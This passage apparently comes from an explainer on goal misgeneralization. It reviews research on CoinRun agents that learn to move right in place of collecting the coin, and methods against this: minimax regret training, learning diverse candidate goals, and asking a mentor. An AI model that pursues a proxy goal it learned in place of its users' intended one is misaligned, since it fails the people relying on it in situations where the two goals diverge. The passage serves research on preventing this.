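Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let the training system search for the revealing levels. The search relies on regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done:

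regret on a level = best possible average reward − agent's average reward

An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them to reduce its largest regret.

Ordinary training can overlook rare failures because it aims for a high average. Suppose a coin is worth 1, and an agent that goes right gets it in every level except the 1% where the goals conflict. Its average reward is 0.99, so training could stop with this agent if the stopping rule only requires an average within 0.02 of the best possible. But the agent's regret is 1 on the levels where the goals conflict, so an adversary that mostly chose those levels would expose the failure.

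Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. Ordinary training can accept an agent that pursues the proxy goal when the share of revealing levels is no higher than the training's tolerance. If an agent's largest regret is within the tolerance of the lowest achievable, its reward is within that same tolerance of the best possible, for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This result assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, and the limit is looser when the agent has only partial information.

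They tested the idea on three maze tasks. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two tasks and 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels. The best combination worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available outside simple mazes. When the same method had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task, where the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

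The developer does not have to know the proxy goal or which levels reveal it. But the adversary must be able to find or create such levels, and the reward in them must be correct. The reward is correct in CoinRun because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. A kitchen simulator could easily generate scenes where the metal bowl is nearer, but someone would still have to specify which bowl the user wants. If the developer doesn't know, the robot has to ask the user.

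### Keeping several goals in play

An agent could instead keep every goal that fits its training and ask when they conflict, as the unanimity rule requires. But separately trained agents might not learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across multiple training runs, so a committee of CoinRun agents would probably agree on moving right. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that the learned goal can vary between runs in other settings, but a developer could not rely on this variation.

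Some methods therefore force the candidates to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes one that learns several functions that fit the labelled data but give different predictions on unlabelled data from the new conditions. A few new labels then show which function to use.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. From the images it collected, their algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one example image of each. Here is how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 test levels:

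| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal the person chose | 71.7% |

A single answer about the goal improved the agent's behaviour across all the levels, whereas the agent in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues needed help repeatedly. But unlike the standard agent, the final agent also practised for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, even though the paper describes the problem as solved. The algorithm is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, so it is hard for others to check how well the method would work elsewhere.

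Pursuing the average of both goals works in CoinRun because an agent can often get the coin and then continue to the right. It would not help a robot that has to put exactly one bowl in the microwave. The method also needs unlabelled examples where the goals diverge, and it must produce the intended goal as one of its candidates.

An agent doesn't need to list goals if it can reliably tell which situations are similar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) derives guarantees for an agent that can consult a mentor. It assumes that an action the mentor has called safe in one situation is probably also safe in similar ones, so the agent needs a measure of the distance between situations. Pixel distance would be a poor choice in CoinRun, because moving the coin changes few pixels but can reverse the correct move. The developer would need a measure that gives the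 coin's position enough weight.
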